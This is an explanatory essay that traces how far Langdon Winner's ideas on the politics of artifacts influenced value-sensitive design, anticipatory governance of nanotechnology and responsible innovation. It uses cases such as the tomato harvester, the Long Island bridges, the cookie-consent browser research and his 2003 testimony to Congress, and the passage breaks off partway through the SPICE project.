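# Langdon Winner's influence on value-sensitive design and responsible research and innovation

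## What did Winner claim, and what would count as influence?

Langdon Winner is an American political theorist of technology who has taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In his best-known work, the 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", he argued that artifacts, meaning anything people make, from bridges to computer programs, can embody forms of power and authority. The essay became a standard text in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another.

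Three later programs try to act on social and moral concerns while people are still developing a technology. Value-sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s, is a method for accounting for human values throughout technical design. Responsible innovation asks researchers, funders and publics to examine the purposes and likely effects of innovation while it is under way; the European Commission's policy version is called responsible research and innovation (RRI). Anticipatory governance aims to build a society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while that is still possible, through foresight, public engagement and work inside laboratories. All three share some ideas with Winner, but whether they got those ideas from him is a separate question, and the answer depends on exactly what he said.

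### The two claims

Winner (1980) began *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* with an objection he took seriously, that only people, not things, have politics. On this view, which he called the social determination of technology, a machine matters only as a product of the social or economic system around it. He accepted this view as a corrective to naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own internal logic and then molds society to fit. But taken literally, it implied that technical things do not matter at all, and he wanted to supplement it with closer attention to the objects themselves. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and the activities within those arrangements, so an artifact can be political in his sense without any link to parties or elections.

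The milder of Winner's two claims is that the invention, design or arrangement of a device can settle an issue in a particular community. One of his examples is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s the company spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic molding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then they had destroyed the local union of skilled molders, as Cyrus McCormick II had wanted. Someone who asked only whether the factory used its machines well or badly would miss this purpose, which had nothing to do with making castings.

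Choices of this kind arise at two points. A community may decide whether to have a technology at all. If it goes ahead, someone still has to choose the features, such as the route of a power line or who gets what access to a computer system. Winner thought people have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place. He therefore compared innovations to laws, which also set up a framework that can last for generations, and thought both deserved the same scrutiny.

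His more troubling claim, which has a strong and a weak form, is that some technologies are inherently political. In the strong form, a technology requires particular social conditions to work, much as a car requires wheels, and the necessity is practical rather than logical. Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which is so lethal that it requires a rigid, centralized chain of command under any regime. In the weak form, a technology is strongly compatible with certain political relationships but does not strictly require them. Advocates of solar energy made a case like this in the 1970s when they argued that small, dispersed installations suit communities that want to run their own affairs. Winner also distinguished conditions inside a technical system, such as the discipline that Friedrich Engels thought unavoidable in a cotton mill, from conditions in the society outside it.

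Winner was careful not to overstate such necessity. Many large systems do well under central, hierarchical management, but he held that their success alone cannot show whether they require it. If someone believes that workers have a right to help run a factory, the usual reply, that this is no way to run a railroad, tends to end the argument without addressing the claim. He used nuclear power to show how pressure to adapt society to a technology builds. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, the risk of theft would give governments a reason for background checks, wiretapping and informers. Winner wrote that none of this is "required" in an absolute sense, but that once the plants are running, the case for adapting social life to them becomes very hard to resist.

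The two claims call for different remedies. A better design can help when a technology is flexible, and it matters who has the power to choose the design. But redesign makes no significant difference to an inherently political technology, so the important decision is whether to adopt it. Winner took what he called a "both/and" position, since a single system may have some flexible parts and some intractable ones. The distinction matters for all three later programs because a method for improving technologies during development can improve flexible ones, but can do little about an inherently political one unless it also allows people to refuse it.

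### The tomato harvester

Winner's fullest example of a political effect that no one conspired to produce is the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. It replaced crews who had walked the fields three or four times, picking only the ripe fruit. Because the machine handled tomatoes roughly, researchers also bred hardier but less tasty varieties. According to studies in California, the harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton.

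Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so buying one made sense only for large operations. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total production rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry.

Nobody seems to have intended this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, whose research Winner used, wrote that the developers of the machine and of the hard tomato had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner's explanation was that American agricultural colleges had for decades favored large agribusiness, so that scientific knowledge, invention and corporate profit reinforced one another. In his phrase, the "technological deck has been stacked long in advance". California Rural Legal Assistance, representing a group of farmworkers and others, sued the university for spending tax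 money on projects that benefited a handful of private interests. The university answered that accepting the charge would mean giving up all research with potential practical uses.

The harvester case is good evidence that a machine can redistribute work and wealth without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because Winner did not estimate how many growers would have left the business anyway. The case is also hard to place under either of his two claims. He grouped the harvester with the flexible technologies and noted that a later design change, the electronic sorter, altered its effects on wealth and power. But he also wrote that the machines' size and cost made them "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing", which is how he described inherently political technologies. He did not explore whether engineers could have built a smaller,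 cheaper harvester, which is the sort of question a design method would need to ask.

### The Long Island bridges

Most readers remember a different example, which Winner took from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses. Moses built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to the story, he had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from his public park at Jones Beach.

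Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in Caro's book, one with the engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with the planner Lee Koppelman, and found no earlier source for the motive. He pointed out that American parkways generally barred buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have let buses in, whatever the height of the bridges. A railroad and a dense network of ordinary roads also served the island. Joerges's wider objection, which does not depend on Moses, was that the power of a built thing usually lies in the rules about who may use it and in who has the authority to set them, rather than in its form.

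In the same issue of the journal, Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, treated the story as an urban legend that no evidence could finally settle, but they still printed a bus timetable at the end of their article. Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, quotes their remark that they had thought of publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, quotes a passage in which they turn Winner's argument on him, describing his bridges as artifacts too, which he designed to keep out arguments about interpretation. This is a neat point about rhetoric, but it tells us little about who could get to the beach. Winner had already answered critics of this kind in 1993. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he argued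 that scholars who study only the "relevant social actors" behind a technology discount other groups whom it affects.

Thomas Campanella, a Cornell historian who had doubted the bridge story, later measured the bridges. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes his results. Clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged 2.73 meters eastbound, against 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 meters on three comparable parkways of the period. Campanella concluded that Shapiro was apparently right. The figures make the intention more believable but are weaker evidence that the bridges kept anyone out. The averages on all four roads are below the twelve feet (3.66 meters) that Winner gave as the height of a bus, and buses could not legally use the parkways anyway.

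The details have also changed in retelling. In the new edition of his 1986 essay collection *The Whale and the Reactor*, even Winner (2020) placed the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways.

If the bridge story is wrong, Winner loses his neatest example of a hidden purpose that persists for decades in concrete. The McCormick machines also had a hidden purpose, but they were gone in three years. Most of the essay doesn't depend on the bridges, including the claim about inherently political technologies. James Sumner, in the same mailing-list discussion as Berry, notes that the bridges take up only three paragraphs, and he finds the argument about nuclear power stronger. The harvester involves no hidden purpose, and neither do the buildings, buses and sidewalks that shut many disabled Americans out of public life, which Winner attributed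 to long neglect. The disability example also answers part of Joerges's wider objection, because steps stop a wheelchair whatever the rules about who may enter. Joerges acknowledged in a note that Winner had looked beyond intended harm for his most important cases.

### Reverse adaptation and Winner's proposals

In the 1980 essay, Winner briefly mentioned that people adapt human ends to technical means, an idea he had developed in *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) under the name "reverse adaptation". In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have, rather than deciding what they want and then finding a tool for it, as we normally suppose. Winner granted that every technology starts out with a purpose, but he was concerned with large systems, meaning whole organizations of people and equipment. The original purpose can become an obstacle to such an organization's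 growth or survival, and the organization may then try to change it.

He described five ways this happens. Large systems control their markets, influence the political bodies meant to regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one is complete, stimulate the needs they serve, and discover crises that justify their expansion. NASA was his example of the search for a mission. After putting men on the moon, the agency proposed a space shuttle, planetary exploration and asteroid colonies, and Winner thought the underlying argument each time was that nobody should break up the aerospace team. Power companies combined two of the patterns when they advertised luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis. Winner did not call the patterns universal, and his examples don't show how common they are.

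Reverse adaptation shifts the question of control from a machine's features to the reasons for having it. A careful review of a design comes too late if an organization has already manufactured the need for it. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner took up the same concern, asking how people could "limit modern technology to match our best sense of who we are".

In the 1977 book, Winner also proposed that technologies should be intelligible to non-experts, be flexible enough for people to change later, and create little dependency. He wanted the people a technology will affect to take part in shaping it. The farmworkers who sued the University of California were in effect asking for this kind of participation, long after the harvester had changed their industry. Participation concerns how a technology is developed, while the other three proposals concern the technology itself, so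 a later program could easily adopt one kind without the other.

### Grades of evidence

Ideas like Winner's are now so common that resemblance to them is weak evidence of his influence. In his 2020 preface, Winner wrote that his "once bizarre heresy has finally become a weary truism". He also named Karl Marx, Peter Kropotkin, Lewis Mumford and Jane Jacobs among the people who had asked about technology and politics before him. A later author may therefore sound like Winner because both read earlier writers such as Mumford.

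Claims of influence therefore need grading, and three grades are enough. The strongest evidence is a text that cites or acknowledges Winner, or a traceable event such as his testimony to the US Congress in 2003. The next strongest is a text that cites a program whose own literature cites Winner. This path is documented, but the later author may never have heard of him. The weakest is resemblance, where a text contains an idea like Winner's but no citation connects the two. Resemblance can suggest where to look, but it does not establish influence.

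A direct citation shows that an author knew of Winner, but it has to be read in context to see what the author took from him. Joerges counted 151 journal citations of the essay and the book that reprinted it by 1998, and showed how freely some authors had rewritten the bridge story. Thomas Haigh, in the discussion that includes Berry's message, complains that people increasingly cite Winner as shorthand for social construction, an approach that Winner attacked. By contrast, *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025), an article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, openly borrows both his question and his objective. In other cases, the ideas are similar but the citation is missing. VSD's interactional position holds that a technology's features favor some values and hinder others, while actual use depends on people's goals. This sounds much like Winner on flexible technologies, but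 the similarity by itself is evidence of the weakest grade.

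## Did value-sensitive design come from Winner?

The two main statements of VSD do not cite Winner. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) sets out the whole method and lists more than a hundred works, none of them his. The book-length account, *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019), also leaves him out of its references. His essay did reach VSD's early literature indirectly, and some of Friedman's collaborators cited him, but VSD's founders credited other people.

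### The citation record

Friedman and colleagues name two forerunners, and the 2019 book opens with quotations from both. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1953 against treating our own gadgets as our masters. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, complained in 1972 that people had handed over to technology even the duty to formulate questions. He thought they asked how to make a thing safe when they should first have asked, "Do we need these things?" This is close to Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, but Weizenbaum published it five years before *Autonomous Technology*. Any resemblance between VSD and Winner on this subject may come from Weizenbaum.

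The 2006 paper also places VSD among four neighboring fields: computer ethics; social informatics, which studies how computer systems work in practice in organizations; computer-supported cooperative work, which designs software for groups; and participatory design, in which future users help design a system. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured literature review, describes participatory design, computer ethics and Winner's branch of STS as developing simultaneously. Several groups may therefore have reached similar ideas at about the same time.

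VSD also drew heavily on psychology. Friedman and Hendry trace its method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Peter Kahn analyzed human agency in computing and called for research on people's moral psychology. Friedman had studied at Berkeley with the psychologist Elliot Turiel, whose work VSD researchers still cite for their claim that certain values are universal. The term "value-sensitive design" first appeared in a 1996 magazine essay by Friedman, which cites 21 works, none of them by Winner. One is "Bias in Computer Systems", which Friedman wrote with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It distinguishes bias that a system takes over from society, bias from technical choices, and bias that emerges later in use. The idea that software can treat a group unfairly, whatever its users intend, is very like Winner's, but the resemblance alone does not show that it came from him. A 2003 handbook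 chapter by Friedman and Kahn reviewed the four neighboring fields at greater length.

The most direct link is *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) by Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. The paper adapts Winner's title and opens with a quotation from his essay. It examines The Coordinator, an office messaging program that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had based on speech act theory, which treats language as a form of action. Users labeled each message with its intent, such as a request or a promise. The program then tracked these commitments and kept a record people could use to hold each other to account. Suchman argued that basing a system on such categories brings in "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". Her argument applies Winner's milder claim to software, since a feature of the program helps settle who answers to whom.

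Four years later, Friedman included Suchman's paper in her edited volume *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, along with a response by Winograd and a commentary by Thomas Malone. Friedman and colleagues also cite the paper. A documented path therefore runs from Winner through Suchman to VSD, and Friedman very probably knew of Winner's essay, but the path does not show what she took from it. The 2006 paper lists Suchman's and Winograd's articles together as literature on "autonomy", meaning people's ability to plan and act toward their own goals, although the two were on opposite sides of the argument. Suchman had written about some people's control over others, but VSD's table lists her article as a source on a value that designers can support.

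### Informed consent and browser cookies

VSD has three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine throughout a project. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom a system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments and other social science methods. In a technical investigation, they examine how a technology's existing features help or hinder a value, or they design new features to support it.

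An early project on browser cookies shows how the three fit together. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a user's computer, often to recognize the user later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected personal identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

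Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the concept of informed consent. Drawing partly on the Belmont Report, the US guidelines for research on human subjects, they arrived at five criteria:

- Disclosure: the user receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- Comprehension: the user interprets that information correctly.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the user's action.
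- Competence: the user has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to give consent.
- Agreement: the user has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

The team then used these criteria to review how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for declining them. But neither browser explained the possible harms and benefits of a cookie. They could alert users when a site was about to store a cookie, but not when it was about to use one, or for what purpose. Internet Explorer users who did not want third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one they are visiting, had to decline them one at a time. As in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie by default and disclosed nothing about it.

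Next, the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Each time a site set a cookie, a colored entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking on an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie. In evaluations during this work, the researchers found that if a browser asks for consent too often, users may become numb to the requests, or so annoyed that they accept or decline by rote. They therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their original concept.

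The project is good evidence that a value can guide engineering in detail and that testing can improve the value's definition. Friedman and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they give no figures on whether people who used the new tools made better-informed choices. They also took cookies as given and asked how users could consent to them, which is a narrower question than Weizenbaum's about whether we need such things at all.

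### The interactional position and Winner's two claims

VSD's founders take an interactional position on how values get into technology. They hold that the features people design into technologies "more readily support certain values and hinder others", but that a technology's "actual use depends on the goals of the people interacting with it". This position lies between two views they reject, that designers inscribe values in a device once and for all and that social forces alone determine its values. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and also works as a pry bar, but it makes a poor pillow. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability and makes privacy difficult.

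This fits Winner's claim about flexible technologies, and he too took a position between two extremes. VSD's UrbanSim example could have come from his essay. The simulation predicts how a metropolitan region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its programmers needed a finer spatial scale to include walking than they would have needed for cars alone. With a coarser model, planners could not have compared policies for walkable neighborhoods well, and driving would have had an advantage before any public debate began. Friedman and colleagues say that UrbanSim is not neutral toward the democratic process but cannot ensure democratic decisions by itself.

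Inherently political technologies are much harder to fit into VSD. The weak form of Winner's claim, strong compatibility, is close to VSD's idea that a technology is more suitable for some activities and values than for others. But the strong form, that a technology requires certain political arrangements, has no obvious place in the interactional position. If the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command, it does so whatever the goals of the people in charge of it.

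It also leads naturally to redesign. The 2006 paper acknowledges that societies occasionally reject a technology, but says that more often people use it, designers revise it in response, and the cycle repeats, as with software updates. This is a fair description of word processors and browsers, the kind of technology that VSD developed alongside, but a much less convincing one of nuclear weapons. The paper lists "hierarchical control vs. democratization", the conflict at the center of Winner's essay, among typical value conflicts. It advises that designers usually treat such conflicts as constraints on a design rather than as either/or choices. Where one value does get in the way of another, it recommends that stakeholders discuss the conflict to find workable solutions. For Winner, a discussion of an inherently political technology would have to include the option of not building it.

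### Nissenbaum, Brey and the Delft school

Some of the people around VSD did bring Winner into design research openly. Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum cite him first when they introduce the idea that technical systems can embody values. Two of the three had worked closely with Friedman. Nissenbaum wrote with her about bias and attended the first VSD workshop in 1999, and Daniel Howe, a former student of Friedman's, coauthored a paper on the Mozilla cookie work. The citation is strong evidence that Winner influenced Nissenbaum's line of research, and it makes his absence from VSD's main statements more noticeable.

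Flanagan and colleagues describe a "pragmatic turn" from a "largely descriptive posture" to one that makes values a goal of design. This is a little unfair to Winner, whose 1977 proposals also set goals for design. But VSD, unlike Winner, gave engineers a procedure for achieving such goals.

The philosopher Philip Brey explicitly connects Winner's work to VSD. In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) wrote that work in STS, including Winner's 1980 essay, inspired the view that computer systems have values embedded in them. He added that VSD incorporates ideas from this approach. Brey had attended the second VSD workshop in 2000, so he knew the program well, but this is his reconstruction, and the founders do not mention Winner in their own histories. Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, also finds roots of values-oriented design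 in the philosophy of technology, but she describes a much wider field than VSD.

The main European center for this work is Delft University of Technology, where VSD's influence is well documented. Friedman and Hendry credit the Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven with bringing VSD to Europe, and he also helped develop responsible innovation. Researchers at the Delft Design for Values Institute edited a handbook on values in design that includes a review of VSD by Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, who both trained in Friedman's lab.

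Two Delft philosophers, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, have also asked whether technology can embody values, which is nearly Winner's question with "values" in place of "politics". They answer that an artifact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and its design is in fact conducive to that value. This definition usefully avoids counting every side effect as an embodied value, but it leaves out the unplanned effects of the tomato harvester. It suits the Long Island bridges better, if the story about Moses is true.

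### Values and power

VSD and Winner differ over the word "values". In "Brandy, Cigars, and Human Values", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, he attacked vague talk of values. He thought the word lumped together reasons, needs and principles that deserve separate arguments, and made them all look like personal preferences. He wrote before VSD existed, but its general definition of a value, as something people consider important in life, is open to the same complaint. The 2006 paper's examples range from friendship and a wise leader to morning tea.

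VSD's best reply is its working definitions. The five criteria for informed consent are specific enough to test a browser against. Friedman and colleagues also define trust as a relation between people, in which we trust others when they could harm us and we believe that they won't. They contrast this with a US computer science board's report, which called a system trustworthy if it performed as expected. A company could meet the board's definition with reliable servers and still give its customers no reason to trust it.

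Proponents of VSD can also deny that values are only preferences. In *Value Sensitive Design*, a short entry for the Public Sphere Project, Friedman maintains that values such as justice and human rights have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. A group's belief in slavery does not make slavery acceptable. The support for this view is weaker than it looks, because the 2006 paper presents the universality of certain values as an empirical finding from psychology and anthropology but also warns that facts do not logically entail values. Even if everyone holds a value, it takes a further argument to show that they should.

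Critics also say that VSD neglects power. Shilton describes continuing disputes in the field about the power of designers and whose values matter. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that low-level employees may have no control over a system, whether or not they use it, and refer readers to participatory design for ways of equalizing power. But they also present VSD's expansion beyond participation and democracy to all human values as an advance. Their table of 13 values that system design often involves includes courtesy and calmness but not democracy. They say the table is incomplete, and UrbanSim's designers did commit to supporting democracy. Even so, VSD treats the distribution of power, which was Winner's main subject, as one consideration among many.

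VSD has a practical answer to part of this criticism because it can produce alternatives. If a standards committee says that a protocol with serious privacy problems is the only reasonable choice, a VSD analysis may yield another protocol that works and protects privacy better. A working alternative gives citizens and advocacy groups a stronger case, and it is a very good response to the claims of practical necessity that Winner complained about. But it helps only if the people in charge can be made to consider it.

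### Stakeholders and the tomato harvester

The harvester is a good test of whose interests VSD considers. VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects although they never use it. Growers who buy a harvester and the crews who run it are direct stakeholders. The pickers it replaces and the small growers who cannot afford one are indirect stakeholders. VSD's rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders who feel strong effects, or to large groups who feel moderate ones, so the pickers would clearly qualify.

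Designers would then ask them. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues did this in a study of office displays that showed live video of a public plaza. Besides testing the effects on office workers, they surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed another 30. More women than men worried about the invasion of their privacy. A similar study of farmworkers might have led the University of California's engineers to consider a smaller, cheaper harvester. VSD also allows a project to start from a value instead of a technology, so a team that began with farmworkers' welfare might never have designed a harvester.

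But VSD does not specify who may refuse a technology. The plaza researchers concluded that future designs should respond to differences in how men and women perceive harm, which leaves the decision with the designers. VSD does protect refusal by individuals. A browser user can decline a cookie, and Friedman and colleagues recommend making it possible to turn off any protocol that releases information. But a tomato picker cannot decline a harvester, because the grower decides whether to buy it. Refusal would need a collective decision by a union, a legislature or the university, and VSD has no procedure for making one.

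## What did anticipatory governance and responsible innovation take from Winner?

Winner suggested that people might decide together about a technology through citizens' panels, in which lay people study a technical question and advise policy makers. He proposed this to the US Congress in April 2003, and within eight months a version of it was part of a federal law on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. That law also led to the research center that developed anticipatory governance. Responsible innovation is connected to Winner through citations.

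### The 2003 testimony

The hearing concerned the social effects of nanotechnology and H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research. Winner testified on April 9 alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the chemist Vicki Colvin and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, published transcript, 2003).

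Winner said he knew too little to judge the forecasts, hopeful or frightening, and doubted that anyone knew enough. He offered three questions to ask before funding the research. Should the country go on trying to dominate nature? Should it let technical means shape social ends? Should it experiment with applications whose effects nobody could reverse? The second was about reverse adaptation, though he did not use the term. He complained of "powerful tools that are going out looking for uses" and thought a national research budget should start from the nation's greatest needs.

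Winner's main proposal was to create small panels of disinterested citizens, chosen much as juries are. They would read documents, hear testimony from researchers and arguments from various sides, deliberate, and write reports with policy advice. He suggested that they begin by asking whether military nanotechnology would make Americans safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was already funding experimental panels of this kind.

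Winner was less enthusiastic about professional ethicists. He wanted rigorous social and ethical research by people with no stake in the outcome, but he advised Congress not to pass what he called a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He said scholars in such fields tend to drift toward comfortable questions and become too cozy with the scientists they study. He also said bioethicists had a great deal to say but "rarely say 'no'", though he gave no evidence of how often they do. To counter these tendencies, he proposed that scholars present their findings in forums open to businesses, environmental groups, churches and others.

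Much of Winner's case was practical. He said that the planners of nuclear power had kept quiet about costs, safety and waste, and that their public support collapsed when these problems became known in the 1970s and 1980s. European countries were now refusing genetically modified food from the United States. This argument is milder than the one in his 1980 essay, and even an enthusiast could accept it. Kurzweil told the committee that panels and public discussion might be better than the breakdown over modified crops. But someone who values panels because they help a technology gain acceptance may not want them to reject one. Winner wanted to leave that possibility open, and said that nobody could stop people from declining a better mousetrap.

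Representative Dana Rohrabacher disliked the idea of panels. He predicted that they would create more quagmires and give a forum to "the very nuts that you are trying to overcome". Winner answered that quagmires were probably inevitable, and that society needed an open, critical debate to work out what the technologies meant to people as well as how they worked.

### From the hearing to the law

On May 1, Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas proposed that the program's advisory committee convene panels of non-experts to make recommendations on social and ethical concerns. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) records that the committee defeated her amendment by voice vote. It also defeated a proposal by Brad Sherman and Chris Bell to reserve five percent of the money for research on social and ethical implications. However,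 the committee wrote in its report that it wanted the program to involve the public, including through public forums.

The full House took up and passed the bill six days later. During the debate, Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the committee, told members that Johnson would offer an amendment to strengthen the bill's response to public concerns (Congressional Record, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003). On May 9 Winner wrote to Stephen Talbott, editor of the newsletter *NetFuture*, that "much to everybody's surprise" his proposal was in the bill. Talbott and Winner (2003) published the message with an abridged version of the testimony. The committee's bill had no panels, so they must have been added on the House floor, very probably through Johnson's amendment.

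What happened in the Senate is less clear. On his blog, Technopolis, Winner recalled hearing during the summer that the panels "had been cut from the bill the Senate passed", but the Senate did not pass a bill until November 18. In the summer it was still working on its own bill, S. 189. The summary of provisions in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) does not mention panels, so the senators may have left them out from the start rather than removed them. But the text the Senate passed in November included them. The House agreed two days later, and President George W. Bush signed the bill on December 3 as Public Law 108-153.

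In the law, the U.S. Congress told the program to hold regular public discussions through means "such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". This was much weaker than what Winner and Johnson had proposed, because officials could comply by holding educational events alone and no one had to respond to a panel's advice. Winner passed on a related warning from Richard Sclove, founder of the Loka Institute, which campaigned for public participation in science policy. Sclove pointed out that the National Institutes of Health already held "consensus conferences", but that these were very different from the open citizens' meetings Denmark used to assess technology. Winner still counted the clause as "one small step for American democracy".

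The same part of the law requires attention to the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman influenced this wording more than Winner did. At the hearing, Sherman asked each witness how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." On May 1 the committee adopted Sherman's amendment on "nonhuman intelligence", which Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) listed among the additions to the bill.

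### How much credit does Winner deserve?

Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz, researchers at Arizona State University, studied the law soon after it passed. Their paper, *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005), describes the language on public participation as a consequence of the hearing. Congressional staff also told them that a Democratic representative had secured the language in exchange for her support of the bill, despite opposition from Republican staff and the Bush administration. Science bills usually need unanimous consent to reach a vote, so a single member can hold one up. The paper doesn't name the representative, but Johnson is the obvious candidate.

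The Loka Institute also deserves credit. Winner's own editor, Talbott, described the proposal as the kind of panel that Loka had "so effectively advocated in recent years". Johnson could have gotten the idea from Loka, from the NSF's experiments or from Winner. The timing favors Winner, because she sat on the committee and offered her amendment three weeks after he testified. She still had to bargain to get the clause past its opponents. His testimony is therefore good evidence that he influenced the law, but he was probably one cause among several.

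Winner has a much weaker claim to the law's other innovation, integrating research on social concerns with the technical research "insofar as possible". The committee's briefing paper for the April hearing shows that H.R. 766 already included this before he spoke. Staff told Bennett and Sarewitz that it was common sense. The staff were thinking of the Human Genome Project's ethics program, which funded a great deal of scholarship but kept it separate from the genetics and gave it no way to influence decisions. Local politics also helped. Senate staff pushed for a national center on the social implications of nanotechnology because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the committee's senior Democrat, could win it.

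### Anticipatory governance at Arizona State

The NSF opened a competition for such a center in August 2004, offering about $2.6 million a year for five years. Arizona State, not South Carolina, won the largest award and set up its Center for Nanotechnology in Society under the political scientist David Guston. The documented link between the law and anticipatory governance is therefore mainly the research mandate, which was not Winner's idea.

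There is even less evidence of Winner's intellectual influence. Guston and Sarewitz had proposed studying a technology's social effects alongside the laboratory work in *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), a year before the hearing. When Bennett and Sarewitz set out the scholarship behind this approach, they cite economists of innovation and STS scholars such as Bruno Latour and Sheila Jasanoff, but not Winner. They mention him only as a witness, calling him "a long-time advocate of increased democratic participation in technological decision making". They end by asking whether the momentum of nanotechnology is "still amenable to anticipatory governance". The question recalls Winner's view that people have the most latitude when they first introduce a technology, but the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced them.

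*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben et al., 2008) divides the approach into foresight, engagement and integration. In foresight, researchers and others work through several plausible futures instead of trying to predict one, so that they are better prepared for whatever happens. Engagement brings lay people into the discussion before products reach the market. Integration has social scientists and humanists work with scientists and engineers in the laboratory. Erik Fisher, for example, joined Roop Mahajan's engineering laboratory and regularly asked its researchers about their decisions as they made them. Fisher and Mahajan had also published an analysis of the law's integration clause.

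The center's main experiment in engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008. The organizers recruited 74 people at six sites around the country to consider the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Participants read background material, met at their own site for an opening and a closing weekend, and in between held online sessions where they could question experts. The group at each site then wrote its own report. The groups generally preferred to spend public money on treating illness rather than on enhancing healthy people, and wanted better public information and effective regulation.

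The forum closely resembled the panel that Winner had described to Congress and, like that panel, it produced written recommendations. It is good evidence that lay people in several places can work through a difficult technical subject and reach usable conclusions. But it was a research project, and no agency had to respond to the participants' recommendations.

Integration fits Winner's views less well. A social scientist working inside a laboratory can raise questions while researchers can still change their plans, as Winner wanted. But the social scientist also depends on the researchers' goodwill to stay there. Winner had warned Congress about just this coziness. A social scientist in that position will find it easier to suggest a safer material than to argue that the project should stop.

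### Responsible innovation and the SPICE project

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, sets out the best-known version of responsible innovation and cites Winner's *Autonomous Technology* and *The Whale and the Reactor*. It defines responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present.

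Stilgoe and his coauthors cite Winner, beside Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, to support the general point that technology is social and political as well as technical. The pairing is odd because Winner attacked Pinch and Bijker's approach in 1993. They explain an artifact by studying how the relevant social groups interpreted it and settled on a design. The citation shows that Stilgoe and his coauthors knew Winner's work and counted it as part of their background, but not that they took his side in this dispute or adopted his claim about inherently political technologies.

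The framework has four dimensions:

- Anticipation: researchers and institutions ask what might happen, including effects that nobody intends.
- Reflexivity: they examine their own purposes, assumptions and commitments.
- Inclusion: they bring in the public and other interested groups early.
- Responsiveness: they change course in the light of what they learn.

It was developed partly through a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its scientists were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. To test the equipment, they planned to spray a small amount of water from a hose held up by a balloon about a kilometer high. The water was harmless, but the test would have been a visible step toward a technology that could alter the world's climate.

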